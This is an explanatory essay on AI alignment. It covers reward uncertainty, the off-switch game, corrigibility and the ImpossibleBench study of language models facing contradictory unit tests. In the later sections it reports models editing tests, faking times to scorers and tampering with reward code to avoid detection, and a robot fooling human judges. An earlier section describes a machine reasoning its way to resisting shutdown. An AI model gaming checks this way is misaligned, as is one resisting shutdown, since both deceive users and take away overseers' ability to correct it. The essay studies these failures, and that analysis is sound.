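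Now Rob meets lava, which Alice never thought of. Her terrain detectors recognise only grass, dirt and targets, so they give lava an arbitrary score, and a robot that took the reward literally might drive straight in. Rob considers whether Alice would think lava harmless or ruinous. Her test lawn had no lava, so her view of it makes no difference to the value of any route there, and she would have been equally likely to write the same reward either way. Rob concludes that the reward is no evidence of her view, and keeps its earlier probabilities.

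The same method applies to the drip. If the makers chose measured pleasure after looking only at ordinary scenes, where pleasure and flourishing rise together, they would have been as likely to choose it whether they wanted pleasure or flourishing, so their choice would give the machine no evidence that they preferred the drip.

### Why the robot must also be cautious

Rob may know that it is unsure about lava and still cross it. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that lava is ruinous. Crossing is worth 10 if the lava is harmless and −20 if it is ruinous, while going round is worth 6 either way.

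Crossing the lava: (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −20) = 7

Going round: 6

A robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors explain in an appendix that such a robot behaves as if it were certain that the average of the possible rewards was the true one. Rob would treat the lava route like a route it knew to be worth 7, so its uncertainty doesn't affect its plan.

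They therefore have the robot draw a sample of the rewards it considers likely and choose the plan that does best in the worst case. If the sample includes a reward that heavily penalises lava, crossing it scores −20 in the worst case, so Rob goes round. The same rule would change the outcome for the machine that preferred simpler readings of its goal. That machine valued the drip at 80 and the flourishing society at 68. In the worst case the drip is worth 0 and the society 60, so a cautious machine would build the society, though it would be no surer of what its makers meant.

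But the worst case depends on where zero is set. Suppose the machine scores every plan relative to the drip. The flourishing society is 40 points worse than the drip if the makers meant pleasure, and 100 points better if they meant flourishing. The drip's worst case is now 0 and the society's is −40, so the machine would pick the drip under the same cautious rule. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors noticed this problem and tested several reference points. The best was the average of what the robot would have encountered in training. That would help here too. If ordinary life scores 50 for both pleasure and flourishing, the drip's worst case is 50 points below it and the society's is 10 points above it, so the machine would pick the society.

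"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. In one version, lava looked like a target to one of the robot's sensors and like grass to the other, and the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each cell, but it still avoided lava much better than a robot that took its reward literally. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted each cell into one of the three known terrains, because the program sometimes labelled lava as a target.

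The paper admits that a cautious robot will avoid good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. It also assumes that rewards are simple weighted sums, and that designers' mistakes are random rather than biased in one direction. The follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have written. This is a strength because the robot can infer a wish that Alice had no way to express, though it can do so only if its prior gives that wish some probability.

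Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because programmers can also make mistakes in the code that interprets the reward. Suppose Rob's records wrongly list a lava field among the places Alice had in mind. A designer who thought lava ruinous would have had about one chance in 200 billion of writing a reward that sent the robot across it, so Rob would conclude that lava was harmless. Planning for the worst case wouldn't help, because a reward that made lava ruinous would almost never appear in Rob's sample of possible rewards.

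### A robot that leaves its off switch alone

A machine that treats people's choices as evidence about its goal may also have a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot whose goal is to do what is best for one person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

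Suppose the robot gives its plan an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. Switching off is worth 0. The person knows which it is, so she will stop the plan only if it is bad:

Act at once: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −30) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Propose and wait: (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 0) = 8

The robot does best by waiting, because it learns from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors prove that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. If the robot were certain that the plan was worth 10, it would expect 10 whether it waited or acted at once, and would have no reason to prefer waiting.

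The robot's reason to wait also depends on how good a judge it takes the person to be. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *q*. Waiting is then worth 8 − 14*q*, which is better than acting at once as long as *q* is below about 43 per cent. But a robot that was certain its plan was worth 10 would expect only 10 × (1 − *q*) from waiting, so even a small chance of error would give it a reason to bypass her. Sometimes it should. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which ought not to offer the child a big red off switch. (Its own model of human error is more realistic than a fixed *q*, since the person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

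The pleasure maximiser has no such reason to wait, since its score doesn't depend on what its programmers like. Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. The paper finds that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that its usefulness falls further when it has more actions to choose from.

### What behaviour leaves open

Both models assume that people's choices show what they want, apart from some errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on that assumption. They divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the process, however irrational, that turns those wants into actions. A machine that observes only the behaviour has to infer both, and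 for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

Suppose people refuse the drip every time anyone offers it. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- They don't want the drip, and they act sensibly on what they want.
- They want the drip more than anything else, and they always do the opposite of what would get it.
- They want nothing at all, and they refuse by reflex.

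Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation wouldn't help it choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, doesn't help here. The explanation by reflex is among the simplest, since it needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses both the wants and the planning. The argument does assume a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity, since the measure depends on the language, but that seems a small assumption.

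They conclude that the machine needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that it can't derive from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Rob needs one too. If its programmers set β at −1 instead of 1, Rob would take Alice for a designer who tends to choose rewards that produce behaviour she dislikes. Her penalty for grass would then lead Rob to lower its probability that she wants to spare the grass, from 50 per cent to 5 per cent. Rob couldn't work out from the reward she wrote that the sign was wrong.

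This result also qualifies the claim that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. The superintelligence could study their brains and everything they had written about their own mistakes, as well as their behaviour, but it would need some idea of what counts as a mistake before it could use that evidence.

### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, generalizes this into an objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty about its goal.

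The entry describes a machine that believes that one of three utility functions is correct and that people know which one. It starts to act on the first, but when it sees its programmers going to shut it down, it infers that the first is wrong and gives each of the other two a 50 per cent chance. Suppose the best compromise between them would score 40 by either function. People left to themselves would pursue the right one and score 60, so the machine prefers being shut down to pursuing the compromise. But it could do better still by avoiding the shutdown, studying people until it knows which function is correct, and then pursuing that function with its superior abilities, for a score of perhaps 100. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

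Designers might try to prevent this by making the machine believe that it can't learn the right function by watching people. But the machine defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour depends on which function is right, so this change would leave it no reason to defer to them.

One could reply that the machine's resistance does no harm in this example. If one of the three functions really is correct, the machine will eventually give people what they want, and do it better than they could themselves. Shutting it down would then be a mistake by their own standards. This is a good reply, and Arbital more or less accepts it, granting that if programmers could specify initial beliefs that reliably led to our true values, they could let the machine improve itself at any speed.

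The serious problem arises when none of the functions the machine considers is correct. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which explains the dispute between Yudkowsky's institute and Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, gives a simple example. A machine meant to satisfy human preferences decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is unsure only which colour that is. It would presumably listen carefully to anything people said about colours. If they tried to switch it off, it might conclude that it had chosen the wrong colour.

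Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* says people would want a machine in this position to allow that the formula by which it learns our values may itself be wrong, and so to let its programmers observe and correct it. The entry adds that the machine can't treat this doubt as just one more uncertainty to average over, and that the doubt is hard to formalise. Loosemore expected something like this humility from any machine that knew it could make mistakes, whereas Arbital thinks designers would have to work out how to build it.

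### Accepting correction as the main goal

Some researchers want a machine's main goal to be *corrigibility*, which means accepting correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it, so that its safety doesn't depend on its conclusions about human values. *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (2024), which restates a proposal by Max Harms, describes a machine that regards itself as a flawed tool and helps its user find and fix the flaws. It normally obeys commands, keeps records of its reasoning, asks the user about its plans when the user would want it to, and shuts down when told to. It also interprets wishes narrowly. If the user would prefer that people in another country not die of malaria, the machine should be slow to conclude that the user wants it to act on that preference.

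Such a machine would address much of Bensinger's worry about the first route. If the farmer asked it to clear the mice from her barn, it would probably check with her before putting down poison.

The post argues that corrigibility has to be the machine's only final goal, because any other could give it a reason to resist correction. For example, a machine with the final goal of never depicting violence might resist a change that would let it report accurately on a company's cruelty to animals. The post reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that a roughly corrigible machine would tend to become more so, though the researcher Wei Dai has doubts. Kruel expected any rational machine to correct itself, but the process Christiano describes begins only once designers have made the machine roughly corrigible.

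The post's definition of corrigibility is less reassuring than its list of behaviours. Under this definition, a corrigible agent does something like what a fully informed version of the user would want. A machine that was sure an informed user would let it keep running would then have a reason to ignore the actual user's attempt to switch it off, which is the problem Arbital described. Requiring the machine to shut down when told avoids this. Harms has also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, as how much the machine empowers its user multiplied by how little impact it has otherwise, but he considers the formula close to what he intends and still wrong.

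*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as a much smaller target than all of human morality. A corrigible agent must, among other things, shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, never stop people from pressing it, and never try to get it pressed. The paper also cites a result that aligning an agent becomes intractable if the set of objectives grows too large, even when the agent has unlimited computing power.

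*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to make a corrigible version of nearly any goal. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, and it chooses one step at a time according to those predictions. Because the predictions already assume that it can prevent changes this way, it gains nothing by actually preventing them. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models given it in their prompts.

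Other recent proposals would train corrigibility into language models. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) suggests having models practise with simulated users and scoring them by a formal measure of corrigibility, or training them on written principles that are only about corrigibility. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses some hope that an agent trained to be corrigible would stay corrigible in unfamiliar situations. It suggests that agents clarify what users want before starting a task and ask for approval before consequential steps such as an expensive purchase. It concedes that such an agent might check in more often than people would like. This would make the agent less useful, much as too much uncertainty makes the robot in the off-switch game less useful.

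These proposals also leave open whose corrections the machine should accept. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), an agent usually has to serve its developer, the organisation that deploys it, an operator and a user, who may want different things. The paper distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including a malicious one. Building an agent that accepts legitimate correction but refuses to be misused is, according to the paper, an unsolved problem. Harms would give up on corrigibility unless the machine answered to someone wise and benevolent who could resist the corruption of ultimate power. Under the weaker condition in the 2024 post, it would be enough for competent and non-villainous people to run most of the leading AI companies and agree to share power.

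## Language models: goals given in words, and tests of whether they are followed as meant

Alice, the engineer in the lava example, had to write her wishes as a formula, but most people now type tasks for AI systems in ordinary language. The system that reads them is a *language model*, a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to give useful answers. Such a system is close to the machine Kruel described to Sotala, whose whole goal was the English sentence "Make people happy."

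In the drip story, one part of the machine stores knowledge of what people mean by happiness, while another part, which programmers wrote earlier, adds up pleasure readings. A language model doesn't need a separate part to hold its goal. It uses the same network to process the request, draw on knowledge of what a dopamine drip does and how people would react to one, and produce the response. Loosemore complained that his critics assumed a machine whose goal was stored apart from its knowledge, and a language model fits that assumption badly.

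### Agents whose goals are sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, base an argument for safety on this difference. They discuss *language agents*, programs that repeatedly call a language model to do different parts of an agent's thinking. The agent's beliefs, desires and plans are English sentences in a file. The program has the model summarise what the agent observes, adds the summary to the beliefs, and prompts the model for a plan that would satisfy the desires.

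One example of goals given in words is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a short biography that includes a job, relationships and goals. The language model picks out the resident's important memories, draws general conclusions from them and drafts a plan for the next day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking for votes. Nobody had written a formula for winning an election, but by evening the whole town is talking about his chances.

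Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare this with systems that learn from a numerical reward. Researchers tried to teach one such system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, but it learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another, in a boat-racing game, circled in a lagoon because hitting the same targets repeatedly earned points. A language agent told in English to put the red bricks on the blue ones would have no reason to flip a brick, because its model distinguishes flipping from stacking.

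They expect stating goals in words to help even when the reward is right but the system learns the wrong goal from it. One experiment trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to go for the gem. The training had never separated colour from shape, much as the scored scenes of picnics and hospital wards never separated pleasure from flourishing. Designers can tell a language agent whether colour or shape matters.

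Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much all this reduces the danger. They start from four probabilities by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, each conditional on the ones before it and on people developing human-level AI:

- Safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones (0.4).
- Some systems will encounter inputs that lead them to seek power (0.65).
- This will go far enough to disempower humanity permanently (0.4).
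- That would be an existential catastrophe (0.95).

Multiplied together, these come to about 10 per cent. In one calculation, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and halve the second:

0.04 × 0.325 × 0.04 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

In a more cautious estimate, they halve the first and third and cut the second by a quarter, which gives about 1.9 per cent. They offer these figures as illustrations, and the two results differ by a factor of nearly forty. Both depend on the assumptions that an agent will pursue what its English goal means and that people can catch a bad plan by reading it.

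### The sentence and the network that reads it

How a network responds to the words in a prompt depends on the dispositions it acquired in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe an example. OpenAI trained an early model, InstructGPT, to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but when a user asked how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. They suggest that it had learned to be helpful whether or not the answer did harm. InstructGPT interpreted the question as the user meant it, but it had not learned what its developers had tried to teach it through training.

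It isn't obvious what it means for a network to have a goal beyond the one in its prompt. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, uses an undemanding definition: a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Attributing a goal usually helps when the system aims for the same outcome in many situations and despite interference. By that standard, writing "Try to win the race" in a prompt isn't enough to give a model the goal of winning, but the model has that goal if it would still try to win when circling in the lagoon earned more points.

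Dung adds two cautions. A poor result doesn't prove that a system has the wrong goal, because a chess program that loses to mediocre players may be trying to win but be bad at chess. A system may also produce a good result without having the right goal, just as people do what others want when they are under threat. An experiment is therefore most informative when the system could easily do what its user meant but could also produce some other result.

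Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that an advanced model, which they call GPT-10, might develop goals of its own. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone. The network also doesn't change while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long scheme in the agent's memory, in words that people could read. A weaker model such as GPT-4 could check each plan before the agent acted on it. Their reply describes Smallville fairly, but it depends on the model not knowing that it is part of an agent, which is less likely if developers train it to be one.

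### Whether GPT-4 should have changed anyone's mind

Barnett (2023) started a long quarrel when he asked, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, whether the good behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 should have made Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger less pessimistic. He accepted that they had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

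Barnett's claim was about what he calls *value identification*, which means producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. A machine could understand our values perfectly and still be useless for this, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 answers ethical questions openly and, in his view, usually reasonably. He thought people would soon be able to show a later model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as the function.

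Barnett quotes several passages to show that Yudkowsky's institute had expected value identification to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human being would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

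Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before matching people at science in general. This matters because the worry about a seed AI assumes that programmers write its goal before it understands people. If the AI understands people early, the programmers can use that understanding while they can still correct it. Barnett suspects that specifying a goal looked so difficult to the pessimists partly because they expected understanding to come late.

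Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he had not, at any time since 1996, expected a superintelligence to find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting our complicated wishes into its preferences, a point he repeated in his later note on the Outcome Pump. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. His point was that the machine might well need good bearings, but improving them gives no reason to expect that anyone will finish it.

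Barnett correctly objected that he had explicitly said nobody expected a superintelligence to misunderstand us, and that Yudkowsky was answering an argument he had not made. Another commenter then summarized the disagreement more usefully, in terms Barnett called reasonably accurate. Yudkowsky holds that human values are a small target, so a machine won't come to care about them by luck. Barnett holds that a very short piece of code can now point to that target by telling the machine to ask GPT what is good.

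A critic replied that code telling the machine to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve the problem. Barnett's defenders found the comparison unfair because a stranger knows little about the decision, takes far too long to consult about every step, and is less intelligent than the machine, whereas a language model's understanding of people can be part of the same system that makes the plans. This answers the objection about practicality, but the code still has to make the machine act on the answer, and the machine must not gain by influencing the answer.

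Another commenter accepted that a better model of the world makes human values easier to point to, but argued that it makes everything else easier to point to as well. Suppose training favours goals that take less information to pick out from what a network knows, and each extra binary digit halves a goal's chances. These figures are invented:

| | Digits for the intended goal | Digits for an unintended goal |
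|---|---|---|
| Early model | 30 | 25 |
| Later model | 10 | 5 |

The intended goal has become much simpler to specify, but the unintended one is still 2⁵, or 32, times as likely if both fit the training equally well and the unintended one takes five fewer binary digits. Nobody has measured how well either goal fits or how many digits it takes. If the intended goal took fewer digits, the same arithmetic would favour it.

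A year later Barnett thought he had written the essay carelessly, and he restated its main idea. Around 2015, he said, many people who worried about AI expected engineers to give a machine a specific goal, which it would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. His point was that language models don't behave like this and usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He was not making the point that they understand English, since everybody expected a superintelligence to do that.

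This is hard to deny as a description of everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to get rid of mice will normally get advice about traps and gaps in the wall rather than a plan to burn down the barn. Kruel's critics can attribute this to training, since developers rewarded the answers people preferred, which were mostly the ones that took the question as it was meant. Barnett's observation is good news for anyone building a machine this way, but he doesn't claim it holds for machines built differently.

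One of his opponents also said the cauldron story was meant to show that even a small task is hard to express as a ranking of outcomes that a powerful machine could safely maximise, not that the broom misunderstood the word "fill". A broom that maximises the probability that the cauldron is full can always find another precaution to take. A critic answered that engineers now routinely train AI systems to do small tasks without drastic side effects. The critic guessed that the pessimists would expect such training to fail once machines made plans too complicated for people to supervise. If so, the two sides agree about most of what present systems do but disagree about whether that behaviour will last.

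### Whether training can correct a preference

Bensinger argued in 2013 that a machine discovers its false beliefs without much help, but not its bad values. One of Yudkowsky's defenders made the same point under Barnett's essay, saying that reality "bites back" at false beliefs but not at wrong preferences.

A reader objected that this is true only if the trainers let it be, since they decide what the network loses points for. If half of its training examples reward doing the right thing, the network loses as many points for a wrong preference as for a false belief. The feedback can also become more detailed over time. A model that has learned never to lie, but not that one may lie to a Nazi to save a life, will lose points on examples where that exception applies.

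The defender replied with an example in which engineers want a machine to fill the universe with diamonds. Training instead gives it the goal of calculating digits of pi, along with the belief that it will get to calculate more of them if it makes diamonds for now. It therefore makes diamonds throughout training and scores as well as a machine with the intended goal, so training does not select against it. This is correct in principle, because no reward can distinguish between two machines that behave identically.

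The objector doubted that training would ever produce such a machine. On this view, a network picks up the tendencies that its training reinforces, and it will not acquire a single overriding goal unless something rewards it for having one. A model that has learned to write code when asked need not be trying to maximise the probability that the code exists. It could follow an argument that seizing every computer on Earth would raise that probability without having any tendency to act on it. Everitt's realistic agent and the pleasure maximiser, by contrast, compare all the plans they can think of by one standard. But developers increasingly want systems that work for long periods and find their own ways round obstacles, and rewarding that may well push a network towards the sort of planning the pessimists have in mind.

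Vojta Kovarik, who sided with Yudkowsky, conceded more than most. He said that current language models do care about our preferences, but that it is hard to get powerful systems to care about them robustly. A system that cared robustly would not also care about other things, such as the accuracy of its predictions. It would extend our preferences correctly to new situations, and it would keep doing so when people built it into a much more powerful agent. Kovarik also offered a test that was easier to check than anything most people in the discussion proposed. He said he would change his mind if a model resisted *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round its rules, without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

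### Coding tasks that nobody can complete honestly

Programmers can give a language model an English description of what a program should do, along with *unit tests*, short pieces of code that run the program and check its answers. The tests are a proxy for the description, as the pleasure readings were for happiness, and the two normally agree. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made them conflict to see which one language models followed.

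They took 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 realistic repairs to large, multi-file programs from SWE-bench, both existing collections of programming tasks. They then had a language model corrupt the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change makes a test require a wrong answer. In one short problem, for example, the correct count of certain numbers between 10 and 20 is 2, but the corrupted test requires 3. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy that requires a different answer, so no ordinary program could pass both.

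The corrupted tests conflict with the description, so a program that passes them must depart from it. The models were instructed to give the description priority, to leave the tests unmodified, and to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description. Zhong and colleagues call the share of tasks that a model passes its *cheating rate*, which would be zero for a model that always followed these instructions.

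OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the large repairs with a one-off change. On those with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 49 per cent. The models cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5 did so on three of the 103 one-off versions (2.9 per cent).

Some of the methods were crude. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told in capital letters not to modify the tests, but it reversed a line in one of them and added a comment explaining why the original line couldn't be right. Other methods took some ingenuity. When a corrupted test required an error code to equal two different pieces of text at once, GPT-5 defined a new kind of object that counts as equal to any text, and wrote in a code comment that this was to satisfy the tests. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a program that counted how many times the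 test had called it and gave a different answer the second time.

These programs are hard to explain as a failure to understand the task. A network that produces an object equal to everything has in some way registered that the test's requirements are impossible to meet. The models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so they weren't cheating only because they couldn't do the work. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because even a shortcut on the harder tasks requires some understanding of the program.

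Older cases of specification gaming were different. In one from 1998, a program learned to land a simulated aircraft by creating a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero. Neither that program nor the system that flipped Lego bricks had access to what its makers wanted. GPT-5 had its user's wishes in plain English, including what to do if the tests were wrong.

The experiment can't always show what a model understood. One task was to make a program use new names for two settings in place of the old ones. A corrupted test passed only if the old name took precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as keeping the program compatible with older versions, which good programmers do worry about. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misread the task.

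METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, reported in 2025 that o3 had replaced the function a program uses to get the time, so that the code scoring its work would receive false times. One developer complained that an AI assistant faced with failing tests had "just casually deleted my test file". In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models in simple settings where cheating was rewarded. In more complex settings, those models sometimes altered their own reward function and training code to score highly and avoid detection. So a model that learns to cheat on some tasks can also cheat on others that were not part of its training.

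### The same model with different instructions

The cheating rates varied widely with details of the set-up. Zhong and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on the short problems with conflicting tests. The loosest told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the tests unmodified. The next dropped the requirement to pass all the tests. The strictest told the model to examine the tests critically, to stop if one contradicted the description, and not to write code that would pass anyway. In a separate trial on the large repairs, they gave the models a phrase to submit if a task needed human attention. Submitting it ended the task at once.

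| Change | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict wording, short problems | 92% to 1% | over 85% to 33% |
| Adding a way to stop, large repairs | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

The 92 per cent is weaker evidence of disregard for the user than it looks. Someone who writes "pass all tests" has asked for that, and a programmer who found a test at odds with the description might reasonably suspect the description. Even without those words, people often supply tests because they want the program to pass them. The strict wording removed the doubt, and GPT-5 then almost always did as the user wished. Charitable interpretation worked well here, but only after the user had spelled out what she meant. With the strict wording, o3's rate was still 33 per cent.

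Strict wording helped less with the large repairs, where GPT-5 cheated on 54 per cent of the conflicting tasks under similarly strict wording and 66 per cent under looser wording. But the set-up put some pressure on the models. They were told to stop when they found a bad test, yet they also received a report of each failed attempt and had to go on for a fixed number of turns. Once GPT-5 had a recognised way to give up, its rate fell to 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1, whose rate had been about the same, improved much less. A good part of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore came from having no acceptable way to report that the task was impossible, which engineers can easily provide.

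More capable models generally had higher cheating rates. If intelligence brought with it a drive to do what was meant, their rates should have been lower. There were exceptions to the trend. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, which suggests that training matters at least as much as capability. The rate also counts only successful attempts, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed would be counted as not cheating.

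Models also tended to cheat more when they had more tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because developers mostly train them in such settings. If so, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can't rely on the model being ignorant of its role in an agent, because developers would have trained it for that role and, in doing so, taught it to make tests pass.

The figures date from October 2025 and describe eight models that their developers have since replaced. The paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* judged in 2026 that language models had become much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal, which may be true of newer models. The tasks are also deliberately abnormal. Few users give a programmer a test that requires two answers at once, so a cheating rate of 76 per cent on these tasks does not mean that models cheat on 76 per cent of ordinary work.

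### From coding tasks to a superintelligence

None of these models is a superintelligence, and none gained its abilities by rewriting itself. Kruel could fairly say that they aren't yet rational enough for his argument to apply to them. Their cheating would then not count against his argument, but he also couldn't cite a polite chatbot that does what its user meant as evidence for it. Google Maps and Watson turned out to be poor evidence for it too.

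The comparison between loose and strict instructions bears on Kruel's argument more directly than any single rate. GPT-5 was equally intelligent when it cheated on 92 per cent of the tasks under loose instructions and on 1 per cent under strict ones. Part of the difference is that the strict wording made the user's intention clearer, which Kruel could accept. But clearer intentions can't explain why giving the model a way to stop reduced the rate so sharply on the large repairs, since that made one of the user's existing requests easier to carry out without changing what she wanted from the program. A model's conduct seems to have depended on its training and circumstances as well as on how well it understood its user.

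The evidence is more mixed as a guide to what future systems will do. People may well build a superintelligence by continuing to train language models. It would then start with a detailed understanding of human wishes and a strong habit of acting on them, which is a much better start than a few lines of code that add up pleasure readings. The habit would have exceptions, though. The coding tasks suggest that these occur where a system has learned to count some measurable result as success and that result differs from what the user wants.

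Developers have a good reason to remove the exceptions they notice. Dung points out that misalignment tends to make a system less useful, and a customer who finds that an assistant has deleted her tests will complain. He also thinks misalignment can be hard to detect, and that more capable systems will be harder to align. Zhong and colleagues had language models check the transcripts for cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the short problems, but only 42 to 65 per cent on the large repairs.

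A trainer who relies on a monitor will reward cheating that the monitor misses, because it looks like good work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a small case of this with human judges. Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to grasp a ball by training it on the approval of people who watched through a camera. The robot learned to hold its arm between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.
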